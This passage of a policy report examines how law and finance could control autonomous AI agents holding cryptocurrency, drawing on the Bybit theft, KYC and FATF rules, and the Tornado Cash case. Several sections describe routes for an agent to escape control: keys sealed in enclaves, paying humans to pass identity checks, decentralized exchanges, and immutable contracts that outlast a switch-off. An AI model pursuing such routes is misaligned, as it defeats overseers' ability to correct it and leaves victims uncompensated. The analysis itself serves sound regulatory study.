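The published reports on Truth Terminal, Freysa, Lobstar Wilde and Spore.fun mention no freeze. Freezing their stablecoins could have had little effect, because their known wealth was almost entirely in bitcoin, ether, SOL and memecoins.

It is difficult to tell from the ledger whether Circle or Tether has ever frozen another agent's wallet, because their lists of frozen wallets contain only addresses. Any of the 4,163 addresses that Tether added in 2025 could have belonged to a program, and a trading agent that had received stolen tokens would look the same as a person who had. Normally, the public would learn that a frozen wallet belonged to an agent only if its operator complained.

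Contesting a freeze puts an operator's anonymity at risk. To recover the money, someone has to approach the issuer or a court, show a right to it and explain where it came from. An agent can't do that in its own name, so the funds stay frozen until a person comes forward to claim them.

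## The Bybit theft: what exchanges and identity checks can stop

A stablecoin issuer can freeze its own tokens, but nobody can freeze ether or bitcoin in a wallet if only an agent has the key. To turn that money into dollars in a bank, the agent normally needs an exchange, and regulated exchanges must identify their customers. The theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 is a good test of how much exchanges can stop, because investigators knew which addresses held the stolen money and exchanges around the world had good reason to refuse it.

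### Where the stolen money went

Hackers took around 401,000 ether from Bybit on 21 February 2025. According to Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack*, they compromised one of the exchange's suppliers and changed the destination address of a transfer, so Bybit itself sent them the ether. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, put the loss at about 500,000 ether, probably because he included tokens that represent ether deposited with validators. Bybit borrowed from investors to replace what it lost.

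Five days later, the FBI's public notice *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) listed 51 Ethereum addresses that the FBI connected to the thieves. The FBI asked exchanges, analytics firms and other businesses to block transactions with those addresses and with money derived from them, but firms could ignore the request. By then the thieves had spread some of the money over thousands of addresses on several blockchains, and the FBI expected them to convert it into ordinary currency eventually.

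Zhou published running totals of the money that investigators could still trace, the money that had been frozen, and the money that had "gone dark", meaning that investigators had lost the trail. Digital Money Box's *Bybit* gives his figures for 20 March, and Devitt's *27% of Bybit Hacked Funds Have ‘Gone Dark’* (2025) reported the next set in April. In June the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, put the recovered share at 3.8 percent, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address Illicit Finance Risks* (2025). The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* gives an undated count from Bybit's own bounty website. The latest figures come from a Bybit statement (2026). The last row of the table converts Bybit's dollar amounts into shares of $1.46 billion, FATF's figure for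 the theft.

| Date | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen | Recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% | not given | Digital Money Box |
| 22 April 2025 | 68.57% | over 27% | 3.84% | not given | Devitt |
| June 2025 | not given | not given | not given | 3.8% | Comsure |
| Undated | not given | over 60% (more than $868 million) | not given | not given | The Defiant |
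| 8 August 2026 | not given | not given | over $30.5 million (2.1%) | about $48.4 million (3.3%) | Bybit |

FATF's 3.8 percent is most likely the same money that Zhou had described as frozen. In the month between Zhou's two counts, the share that investigators could no longer trace rose by 20 percentage points, or about $280 million, while the frozen share rose by 0.3 points, or about $4 million. Almost 18 months after the theft, frozen and recovered money totaled about $79 million, or 5.4 percent of what was stolen.

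On 20 March, investigators could trace nearly 89 percent of the money, but less than 4 percent was frozen. By then the thieves had converted about 86 percent of the money into 12,836 bitcoin, spread over 9,117 wallets. Anyone could see those wallets on the ledger, but nobody could block a payment from them. An exchange can freeze only funds deposited with it.

The small frozen total has two very different explanations. If a is the share of the stolen money that reached cooperating exchanges, and c is the share of those deposits that they recognised in time, then the frozen share is

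f = a × c

Bybit reported that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen about 2.1 percent of the stolen funds. The published totals fit a case where 4.2 percent reached them and they recognised half of it, but also one where 42 percent reached them and they recognised one dollar in 20. If only a small share reached them, that could even be a success, because thieves who expect a freeze will stay away, and the amount frozen doesn't measure this effect.

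In August 2026 Bybit also announced that it had sued North Korea in federal court in Washington and obtained a preliminary injunction that prohibits anyone from moving the stolen assets it has identified. The defendants include "John Does", unidentified people who hold or move the money. A judge can therefore restrain assets without knowing whose they are, and could do the same to an agent's assets. But Bitcoin's nodes don't check transactions against court orders, so the injunction has an effect only if the coins reach a company that obeys the court.

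The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 has had a much better outcome so far. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, or 46 percent, according to The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026). Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack* attributes $2.7 billion of the frozen money to Tether and Circle, which leaves around $0.2 billion, about 3 percent of the theft, for exchanges and everybody else. That figure is rough because the two totals come from different days, but it is close to Bybit's. The improvement came from the stolen stablecoins, and there is little sign that exchanges got better at catching the rest.

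### What the rules require of an exchange

Exchanges check identities because governments punish them if they don't. In 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to US charges that included anti-money-laundering failures and sanctions violations, and agreed to pay over $4 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

The American rules depend on a distinction that FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, drew in March 2013 between users, exchangers and administrators of virtual currency. A user obtains the currency to buy goods or services on its own behalf. An exchanger trades it as a business for ordinary money or other virtual currency, and an administrator issues it as a business and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters, so they must register with FinCEN, verify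 their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. When a customer sends $3,000 or more, the firm must also pass the customer's name to the next firm in the chain.

Users have none of these duties. Allen and colleagues give the example of a miner that spends the coins it has mined, and a 2014 FinCEN ruling extended the user category to companies that trade cryptocurrency only for themselves. An agent that pays for its server, mines as Alibaba's ROME did, or trades its own balance is therefore doing what a user does. FinCEN's rules apply to persons with a legal identity, so strictly speaking the user is the agent's operator. If the operator had the agent change money for strangers, the operator would become an exchanger.

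FATF's standards draw a similar line across most of the world. FATF can't make law, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. It wants countries to license or register "virtual asset service providers", which include exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys. Under its travel rule, a firm that sends cryptocurrency for a customer must also send the names of the payer and the recipient to the recipient's firm. If the other end of the transfer is a self-custodied wallet, which FATF calls "unhosted", there is no firm to receive the names, so FATF's 2021 guidance expects the exchange to collect them from its own customer.

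FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) identifies payments between two unhosted wallets as a vulnerability because no regulated intermediary is involved. The latest update, FATF (2026), published in July, recommends that exchanges apply stricter checks to higher-risk unhosted wallets and use software that traces funds on the ledger. It leaves direct payments between unhosted wallets to the police and anyone watching the ledger.

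Compliance with the standards is also uneven. In FATF's 2026 survey, 83 percent of respondents had passed a travel rule law, but almost half of those had never taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. Offshore exchanges remain a problem too. German authorities shut down one exchange, eXch, that Bybit describes as a channel for the stolen money.

The European Union goes further. Since 30 December 2024, its regulation on transfers of funds has required crypto firms to collect the names of both parties whatever the amount. If a customer sends more than €1,000 to a self-hosted wallet, or receives more than that from one, the firm must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet. European Banking Authority guidelines let the firm do this by, for example, asking the customer to sign a message with the wallet's key or to send back a small fixed amount. The regulation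 does not cover direct payments between people that involve no crypto firm.

Suppose a fan wants to give an agent €5,000 in USDC from an account at a French exchange. The exchange asks for the recipient's name and checks whether the fan controls the receiving address. The fan doesn't control it. That doesn't make the gift illegal, but the exchange has to weigh the risk and could refuse. For a €500 gift, it would still ask for the recipient's name but wouldn't have to check who controls the wallet. If the fan already has the USDC in a self-custodied wallet, no firm has to check anything.

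A second EU law, the anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, applies from 10 July 2027. It bans crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts, and accounts that hide transactions with privacy coins, currencies designed to conceal who paid whom. Customers will have to show identification even for a single transaction without an account, with full checks from €1,000. Firms will also have to assess and reduce the risk of transfers to or from self-hosted wallets, for instance by finding out who is at the other end. The ban doesn't cover companies that only make wallet software or hardware and don't control customers' keys, so an agent will still be able to use such software.

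### Where an agent meets an identity check

Applied to an agent with a plain-key account, these rules produce checks at a few points and nothing in between:

| What the agent does | Who must check identity | What the firm looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a key and an address | Nobody | Nothing |
| Receives money from another self-custodied wallet | Nobody | Nothing |
| Receives over €1,000 from a customer of an EU exchange | The sender's exchange | The sender's identity, the recipient's name, and whether the sender controls the agent's address |
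| Pays another self-custodied wallet | Nobody | Nothing |
| Swaps tokens on a decentralized exchange | Usually nobody | Sometimes whether the address is on a blocklist |
| Opens an account at a regulated exchange | The exchange | A person's or company's legal identity |
| Withdraws the proceeds to a bank | The bank, in addition to the exchange | The identity of the account holder |

None of these checks limits how much a customer can own, as long as the customer has a good answer if the exchange asks where a large sum came from. Identity checks therefore act as a barrier between an agent's cryptocurrency and bank money, and an agent that never exchanges one for the other can become as rich as its donors and customers make it.

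An agent can't truthfully pass the check in its own name. From 2027 an EU firm will have to record an individual's name, date and place of birth, nationality and address, or a company's legal form, registered address and representatives. It will also have to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the customer. If a company has no such owner, the firm will record its senior managers instead. Even if a company's only valuable asset were an agent, the exchange would still have a person's name on file.

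Usually a person opens the account and the agent uses it. Coinbase for Agents, which has order limits and auto-stop, works this way. The person is the legal customer and owes the tax on any profits. The exchange can suspend the account, and a court or tax office knows whom to approach. Having a human customer therefore restores nearly every control that self-custody removes. It also makes the phrase "the agent's money" inaccurate.

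The harder case is a person who sells coins on behalf of an agent whose key is in an enclave. The exchange sees an ordinary customer making a deposit. An EU exchange has to find out whether the customer controls the sending wallet if the deposit is over €1,000. A signed message proves that whoever holds the key cooperated, but the agent can sign as easily as a person could, and the exchange can't tell the two apart. The legal check then depends on the customer's statement, and a customer who claims to control a wallet that only the agent can use has given false information to a financial firm.

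Official guidance on AI agents as customers is hard to find. The nearest American text is FinCEN's 2019 guidance on automated programs that accept and transmit value. It treats them like cryptocurrency kiosks, making the owner or operator responsible for registering. That covers an agent that provides a financial service, but doesn't explain how an exchange should deal with an agent that is a customer. The summary of FATF's July 2026 update lists stablecoins, unhosted wallets, offshore exchanges and decentralized finance as risks, but not AI agents, though FATF does want countries to assess "emerging technologies". Some companies sell "know your agent" schemes that tie an agent to a verified person, but no rule described here gives an exchange credit for using one.

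So the existing rules apply by default, and they are fairly clear. An exchange that finds software behind an account must identify the person the software acts for. If nobody comes forward, the exchange cannot lawfully accept the customer.

### What a state-backed thief has that an agent may lack

North Korea's hackers can draw on patient people with passports and bank accounts. In late 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker who had helped North Koreans get remote jobs at American companies. The AZB's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* describes how the helpers provided their own, false or stolen identities and kept the companies' laptops in American homes, so the workers seemed to be in the country. The schemes affected more than 136 companies and earned North Korea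 over $2.2 million.

These identities were used to get jobs, and the case doesn't show that anybody opened exchange accounts with them. It does show how a customer who can't pass an identity check may find someone else to pass it. An agent starts without a network of people willing to do this, so an identity check should stop it more reliably than it stops a state. The case also shows that lending an identity is risky, because the lender can be found and imprisoned.

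An agent may be able to find its own helpers, though. Ayrey helped Truth Terminal legally and for little or no pay. An agent with money could offer a fee, which is the kind of recruitment Marino and Juels worry about. As AI systems get better at imitating a person on camera or in documents, some may pass a weak check without a helper.

In other ways the agent has an easier task than Bybit's thieves, who had to deal with a published list of addresses, a bounty programme that encouraged strangers to trace the money, and firms that specialise in following it. Despite these efforts, only 3.84 percent of the money was frozen two months after the theft, by Zhou's count. An agent that earned its money honestly would not be on any such list. If its operator or a friend deposited the coins at an exchange, the staff would have no reason to refuse them.

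An agent may not need an exchange. A state that steals $1.5 billion wants to buy things from sellers who expect ordinary currency, which is why the FBI predicted that the thieves would convert the money. An agent that needs only a server and a model can pay in USDC if its suppliers accept it. Listing addresses would therefore probably work less well against an honest agent than the Bybit case suggests, while an identity check would probably cause more trouble for an agent that needed a bank.

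### Trading without an exchange account

An agent can use a decentralized exchange for some of what a company-run exchange does. The agent's program sends ether to a trading pool, and the pool's contract sends back USDC at a price set by the same formula that priced Truth Terminal's memecoins. The agent needs a key and money for the fee, but not a customer account that a company could refuse. A company may run a website for the pool and block certain addresses there, but anyone who can reach the network can still use the contract.

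An agent that receives gifts in dozens of memecoins can use the pool to swap them for the one currency its suppliers accept, as long as the pool has enough liquidity. The pool can't pay into a bank account.

Regulators have struggled to find anyone responsible for these pools. FATF divides decentralized finance into arrangements whose controllers are easy to identify, those whose controllers are hard to identify, and those that are truly decentralized. Its standards apply to the first two groups. It concedes that regulators can't readily apply them to the third, for which it recommends other measures without prescribing any. Of the 142 jurisdictions in its survey, 44 said their measures cover decentralized finance, four had imposed licensing or registration requirements, and two had licensed or registered anyone.

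In its March report, FATF mentions allow-listing, in which a stablecoin's contract accepts only pre-approved addresses. Circle and Tether instead use deny-lists, which block particular addresses and let all others transact. Allow-listing would extend identity checks to self-custody if issuers verified an address's owner before approving it. An agent with no legal identity could then not receive the coin, even as a gift.

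An allow-list could also support a holding cap, which self-custody otherwise makes almost impossible. With a cap of $10,000 per address, an agent with 50 addresses can own $500,000. If the contract instead adds up all the addresses registered to one verified person and tests whether

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ $10,000

where each b is the balance at one address, opening more of them gains nothing. The planned digital euro would have a limit of this sort on what each person may hold, with banks or payment firms checking who the person is.

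The big dollar stablecoins don't work this way, and their issuers have strong reasons to avoid it. Sellers like USDC because anyone can pay with it, and a coin that only approved customers could use would lose users to one without that limit. Even with an allow-list, an agent that found 50 people to register on its behalf could hold its $500,000 again. It could also keep any amount in ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer to maintain a list.

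## Tornado Cash: what the law can do when no one operates the code

No issuer can freeze an agent's ether or bitcoin, but a government can forbid people to deal with the address that holds it. The US Treasury took a similar step in August 2022 against Tornado Cash, a privacy program on Ethereum that its developers could no longer change or switch off. The case did not involve AI, but it is the closest legal precedent for an agent without an operator. Courts had to decide whether a government can block code that nobody controls, and whether the developers are responsible for what strangers did with it.

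### How the program works

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who connects a person with one address can follow that person's payments. Tornado Cash breaks the trail by pooling deposits. The federal appeals judge Don Willett explained the process in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). A user who wants to hide 100 ether sends them to a contract that handles only deposits of that size and gets a secret code. The contract later pays 100 ether to any address that someone submits with a valid code. If the pool has only one depositor, the link is obvious, but if it has a thousand, an observer with no other clues has a one in a thousand chance of guessing right.

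Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others launched Tornado Cash in 2019 and at first could update its pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts permanently unchangeable.

Other parts could still be changed, including a registry of "relayers". A new address has no ether for the network fee, and sending it some would recreate the link that the user wants to hide. A relayer therefore pays the fee and deducts it, plus its own charge, from the withdrawal. Most such withdrawals also involved a small payment to people who had bought and locked up TORN, the project's token. If each of the three charges were 1 ether, a user who withdrew 100 ether would receive 97.

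### What the sanctions stopped

The Treasury blocked any Tornado Cash property in the United States or in American hands, and forbade Americans to send it money or receive money from it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the sum laundered since 2019 at more than $7 billion. The thefts it lists total about $559 million, or 8 percent of that, so the larger figure probably counts nearly everything that had passed through Tornado Cash. Some of that money was lawful, including funds from a user who had donated to Ukraine and did not want Russian hackers to trace the gift to him.

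Companies reacted within days. GitHub took down the developers' code and suspended their accounts, but restored the code after the Treasury explained that people could still publish and study it. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum, refused requests to the contracts, and the project's website went offline. Several trading websites turned away wallets that had received money from the pools. Somebody then sent small sums from Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities, who couldn't refuse them. Someone could do the same to an agent with a public address.

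The contracts kept running. Deposits fell steeply but never stopped, and by 2024 they had made up much of the decline. Willett observed that the North Korean hackers the Treasury was targeting could still withdraw their money. Law-abiding Americans with deposits in the pools had to apply for a licence first.

### Blocks that left the transactions out

The sanctions also affected how Ethereum recorded payments. Specialist firms assemble blocks for most validators, and intermediaries called relays pass each finished block to whichever validator is next. Several relays refused blocks that contained transactions with sanctioned addresses. The largest of these relays belonged to Flashbots, some of whose developers later worked on tee_hee_he. The share of new blocks that came through relays that refused these transactions peaked at about four in five in November 2022, then fell below half by early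 2023 as validators switched to relays that accepted them.

If a share q of blocks leaves a transaction out, and each block is independent of the last, the transaction waits on average

1/(1 − q)

blocks. At q = 0.8 that is five blocks, or one minute at 12 seconds each. The chance that it is still waiting after five minutes is 0.8^25, or 0.4 percent. Even if 99 percent of blocks filtered, the average wait would be 20 minutes. To keep a payment out for good, the filtering validators would have had to reject other people's blocks that contained it, with enough votes to prevail, and they did not attempt this. A blacklisted agent paying for its server would hardly notice a delay of a minute.

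### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury and initially lost in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (*Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*, 2023). The judge compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers a deal to anyone who puts money in, and concluded that they were property.

On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reversed this. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government therefore had to show that the pools were property, that Tornado Cash was a person or entity it could list, and that this entity had an interest in the pools. The court dealt only with the first point.

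Willett held that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner can ordinarily keep other people out, which nobody can do with the pools. The Treasury had argued that its own definition of property includes contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools has only software on the other side. He said the pools aren't a service either, because a service takes human effort and the pools are a tool that does nothing until a user prompts it. He also rejected the comparison to a vending machine, which has an owner who can unplug it.

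The ruling covers only smart contracts that no one can change. Willett accepted that developers can disconnect a changeable contract, so his reasoning would not protect a smart contract account that has an owner's key. The decision interprets one statute, which Congress can amend, and it binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, before the case ended, according to its notice to the Texas court, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2025). It cited "novel legal and policy issues", as WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reported, and described the removal as a matter of its own discretion. It argued that the users now had everything they were entitled to. The users objected that the government was trying to escape a judgment, according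 to *A Whirlwind of Change* by the law firm Paul Hastings. In late April, the Texas court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

OFAC (2025), the Treasury's sanctions office, gave notice that one individual's property remained blocked despite the delisting. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) identifies him as Semenov.

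### The prosecutions of Storm and Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The court also confiscated cryptocurrency worth €1.9 million and a Porsche. The judge, Henrieke Slaar, counted the design itself against him, saying that Tornado Cash was by its nature and design a tool for criminals. Another Dutch court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025 so he could prepare his appeal.

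American police arrested Storm in August 2023. Two years later a Manhattan jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* describes one as conspiring to launder more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency. The other was conspiring to evade sanctions by keeping the program running after the Treasury had put it on the sanctions list.

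Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on every count. At the hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied. She did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked for an October 2026 retrial on the two undecided charges.

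Prosecutors say that Storm did more than write the program, because he deployed it, maintained it and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers cite Cox v. Sony, a recent Supreme Court ruling about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music, to argue that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. One prosecutor went further and implied that anyone whose money had mixed with criminals' money might be liable too, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

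After the verdict, however, Justice Department official Matthew Galeotti said that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime. He added that the department would bring no new prosecutions over truly decentralized software that only automates payments between users.

Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service, had an operator in the ordinary sense. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for running it. Part of the dispute was over the forensic evidence that linked him to the service. In the case of Tornado Cash, the program's developers are known, and the dispute is over whether anyone runs it.

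### An agent can be unplugged

Willett's reasons for sparing the pools mostly don't apply to an agent. A pool runs on every Ethereum node, whereas an agent needs a particular machine and a model, and somebody supplies each. An agent is closer to the vending machine than to the pool, even if the person who installed it can no longer get at its money. It can also start a payment itself, while a pool waits for a user, so it is harder to describe as a passive tool.

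The analogy becomes exact if an agent writes a contract that nobody can change and puts its money there. Allen and colleagues list such "rogue smart contracts" as a danger alongside unstoppable agents. The contract would outlast the agent, like the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine. In the Fifth Circuit, the government could not sanction the contract under the 1977 act.

If an agent uses its own wallet to do harm, a court can act against several people and companies. No court has settled how the law treats them, so the table gives the most likely position.

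| Party | Likely ground for a charge or lawsuit | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Criminal purpose, carelessness, or running the agent for profit while knowing of the harm | Use any kill switch or update key; pay damages |
| Funder | Knowingly financing a crime | Stop paying; give up profits |
| Host | Little, unless it knew and carried on | Switch off the machine; hand over records |
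| Model supplier | A defective product, or knowing assistance | Close the account |

Qu and colleagues cite one precedent for suing the makers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. This early ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable. Cox v. Sony may matter more for hosts and model suppliers, since they are in much the same position as Cox, an internet provider.

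Storm's case suggests that a deployer's conduct after launch will matter a great deal. Spore.fun's developers patched their agents and had a kill switch, so they would look more like Storm as the prosecutors describe him than like authors who had walked away. If maintaining a program exposes its author to prison, the author's safest course is to give up all control at the start, which leaves the public with an agent nobody can correct. A court could avoid rewarding that choice by treating the launch of an agent without an off switch as careless in itself. Slaar's reasoning about design lends that approach some support.

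### Who owns the money

An agent can hold the key to a wallet, but no legal system treats it as an owner, so the money must legally belong to some person or to nobody.

Who owns an agent's money probably depends on where it came from. What the agent earns would ordinarily belong to whoever deployed it, as a machine's takings belong to the machine's owner. Stolen money still belongs to the victim. Gifts are harder, because an agent isn't a legal person and so can't receive them. A court would have to decide whether the donor meant the money for the deployer or should get it back. Truth Terminal's creator avoided the problem by setting up a foundation. If nobody has a claim to the money, it goes to the Crown under English law, and American states have comparable rules.

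Money sealed in an enclave is probably still property, though a strict reading of Van Loon might suggest otherwise because no human can use it or keep others out. Somebody owned the coins before the agent received them, and people don't lose title to a thing because they can't get at it. The Treasury took this view of Tornado Cash when it offered depositors licences to retrieve their money from pools that nobody controlled. Sanctions on an agent's wallet would still require a foreign interest, such as a foreign deployer's share of the income. An American deployer would not supply one.

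When a deployer legally owns an agent's funds but does not hold the key, the agent's victims may not be fully paid. Suppose a sealed agent with $2 million in ether defrauds someone of $500,000, and a court holds the deployer liable. If the deployer has only $50,000 in other assets, the victim recovers only that amount, even though the $2 million is still visible on the ledger. If the agent held USDC instead, the victim would have a real prospect of being paid, because Circle can freeze it.

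### Making the agent a defendant

Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's. A court could then sue, fine or restrain the agent itself, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They present this as a practical device that implies nothing about rights. It would give courts a defendant with assets even after the deployer had disappeared.

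Their main worry is that full personhood would let people hide behind their agents. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $20,000 a year and has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, so a deployer liable for it would not launch the agent. If the agent is a separate legal person that holds $10,000, and the deployer is not liable, the deployer's expected loss is 5 percent of $10,000, or $500. Launching the agent is now profitable, and launching ten is ten times as profitable. A compulsory bond would have to reach $400,000 before the expected loss matched the income.

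Qu and colleagues therefore propose letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, while people who materially enabled the deployment or benefited from it remain liable, especially if they left out safeguards that the law required.

The power to freeze has the same gap as Bybit's injunction, since nobody could freeze ether held by an agent in an enclave. The law could require deployers to build in a co-signer who obeys courts. An agent with a co-signer would no longer be sealed, and deployers who left the co-signer out would be liable for the missing safeguard. A bond doesn't have this gap because the deployer pays it before the agent starts.

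The phrase "materially enable" could also apply very broadly, because every host and model supplier enables an agent. If they were liable for whatever it did, they would probably demand identity documents from every customer. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, a crypto lobbying group, similarly objected that the case against Storm would make lawful work criminal once enough criminals used the result. Limiting liability to suppliers who ignored a specific warning would address much of that objection, but somebody would first have to trace the harm to a particular machine.

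None of these rules deters a deployer who expects to stay anonymous. Storm and Pertsev were easy to find, but the team behind Freysa never gave their names. Qu and colleagues concede that regulation would mostly reduce deployments by people who comply with it. If the deployer is unknown, a court can still order the host to switch off the machine. But if that destroys the only copy of the key, no victim can be paid from the agent's ether.
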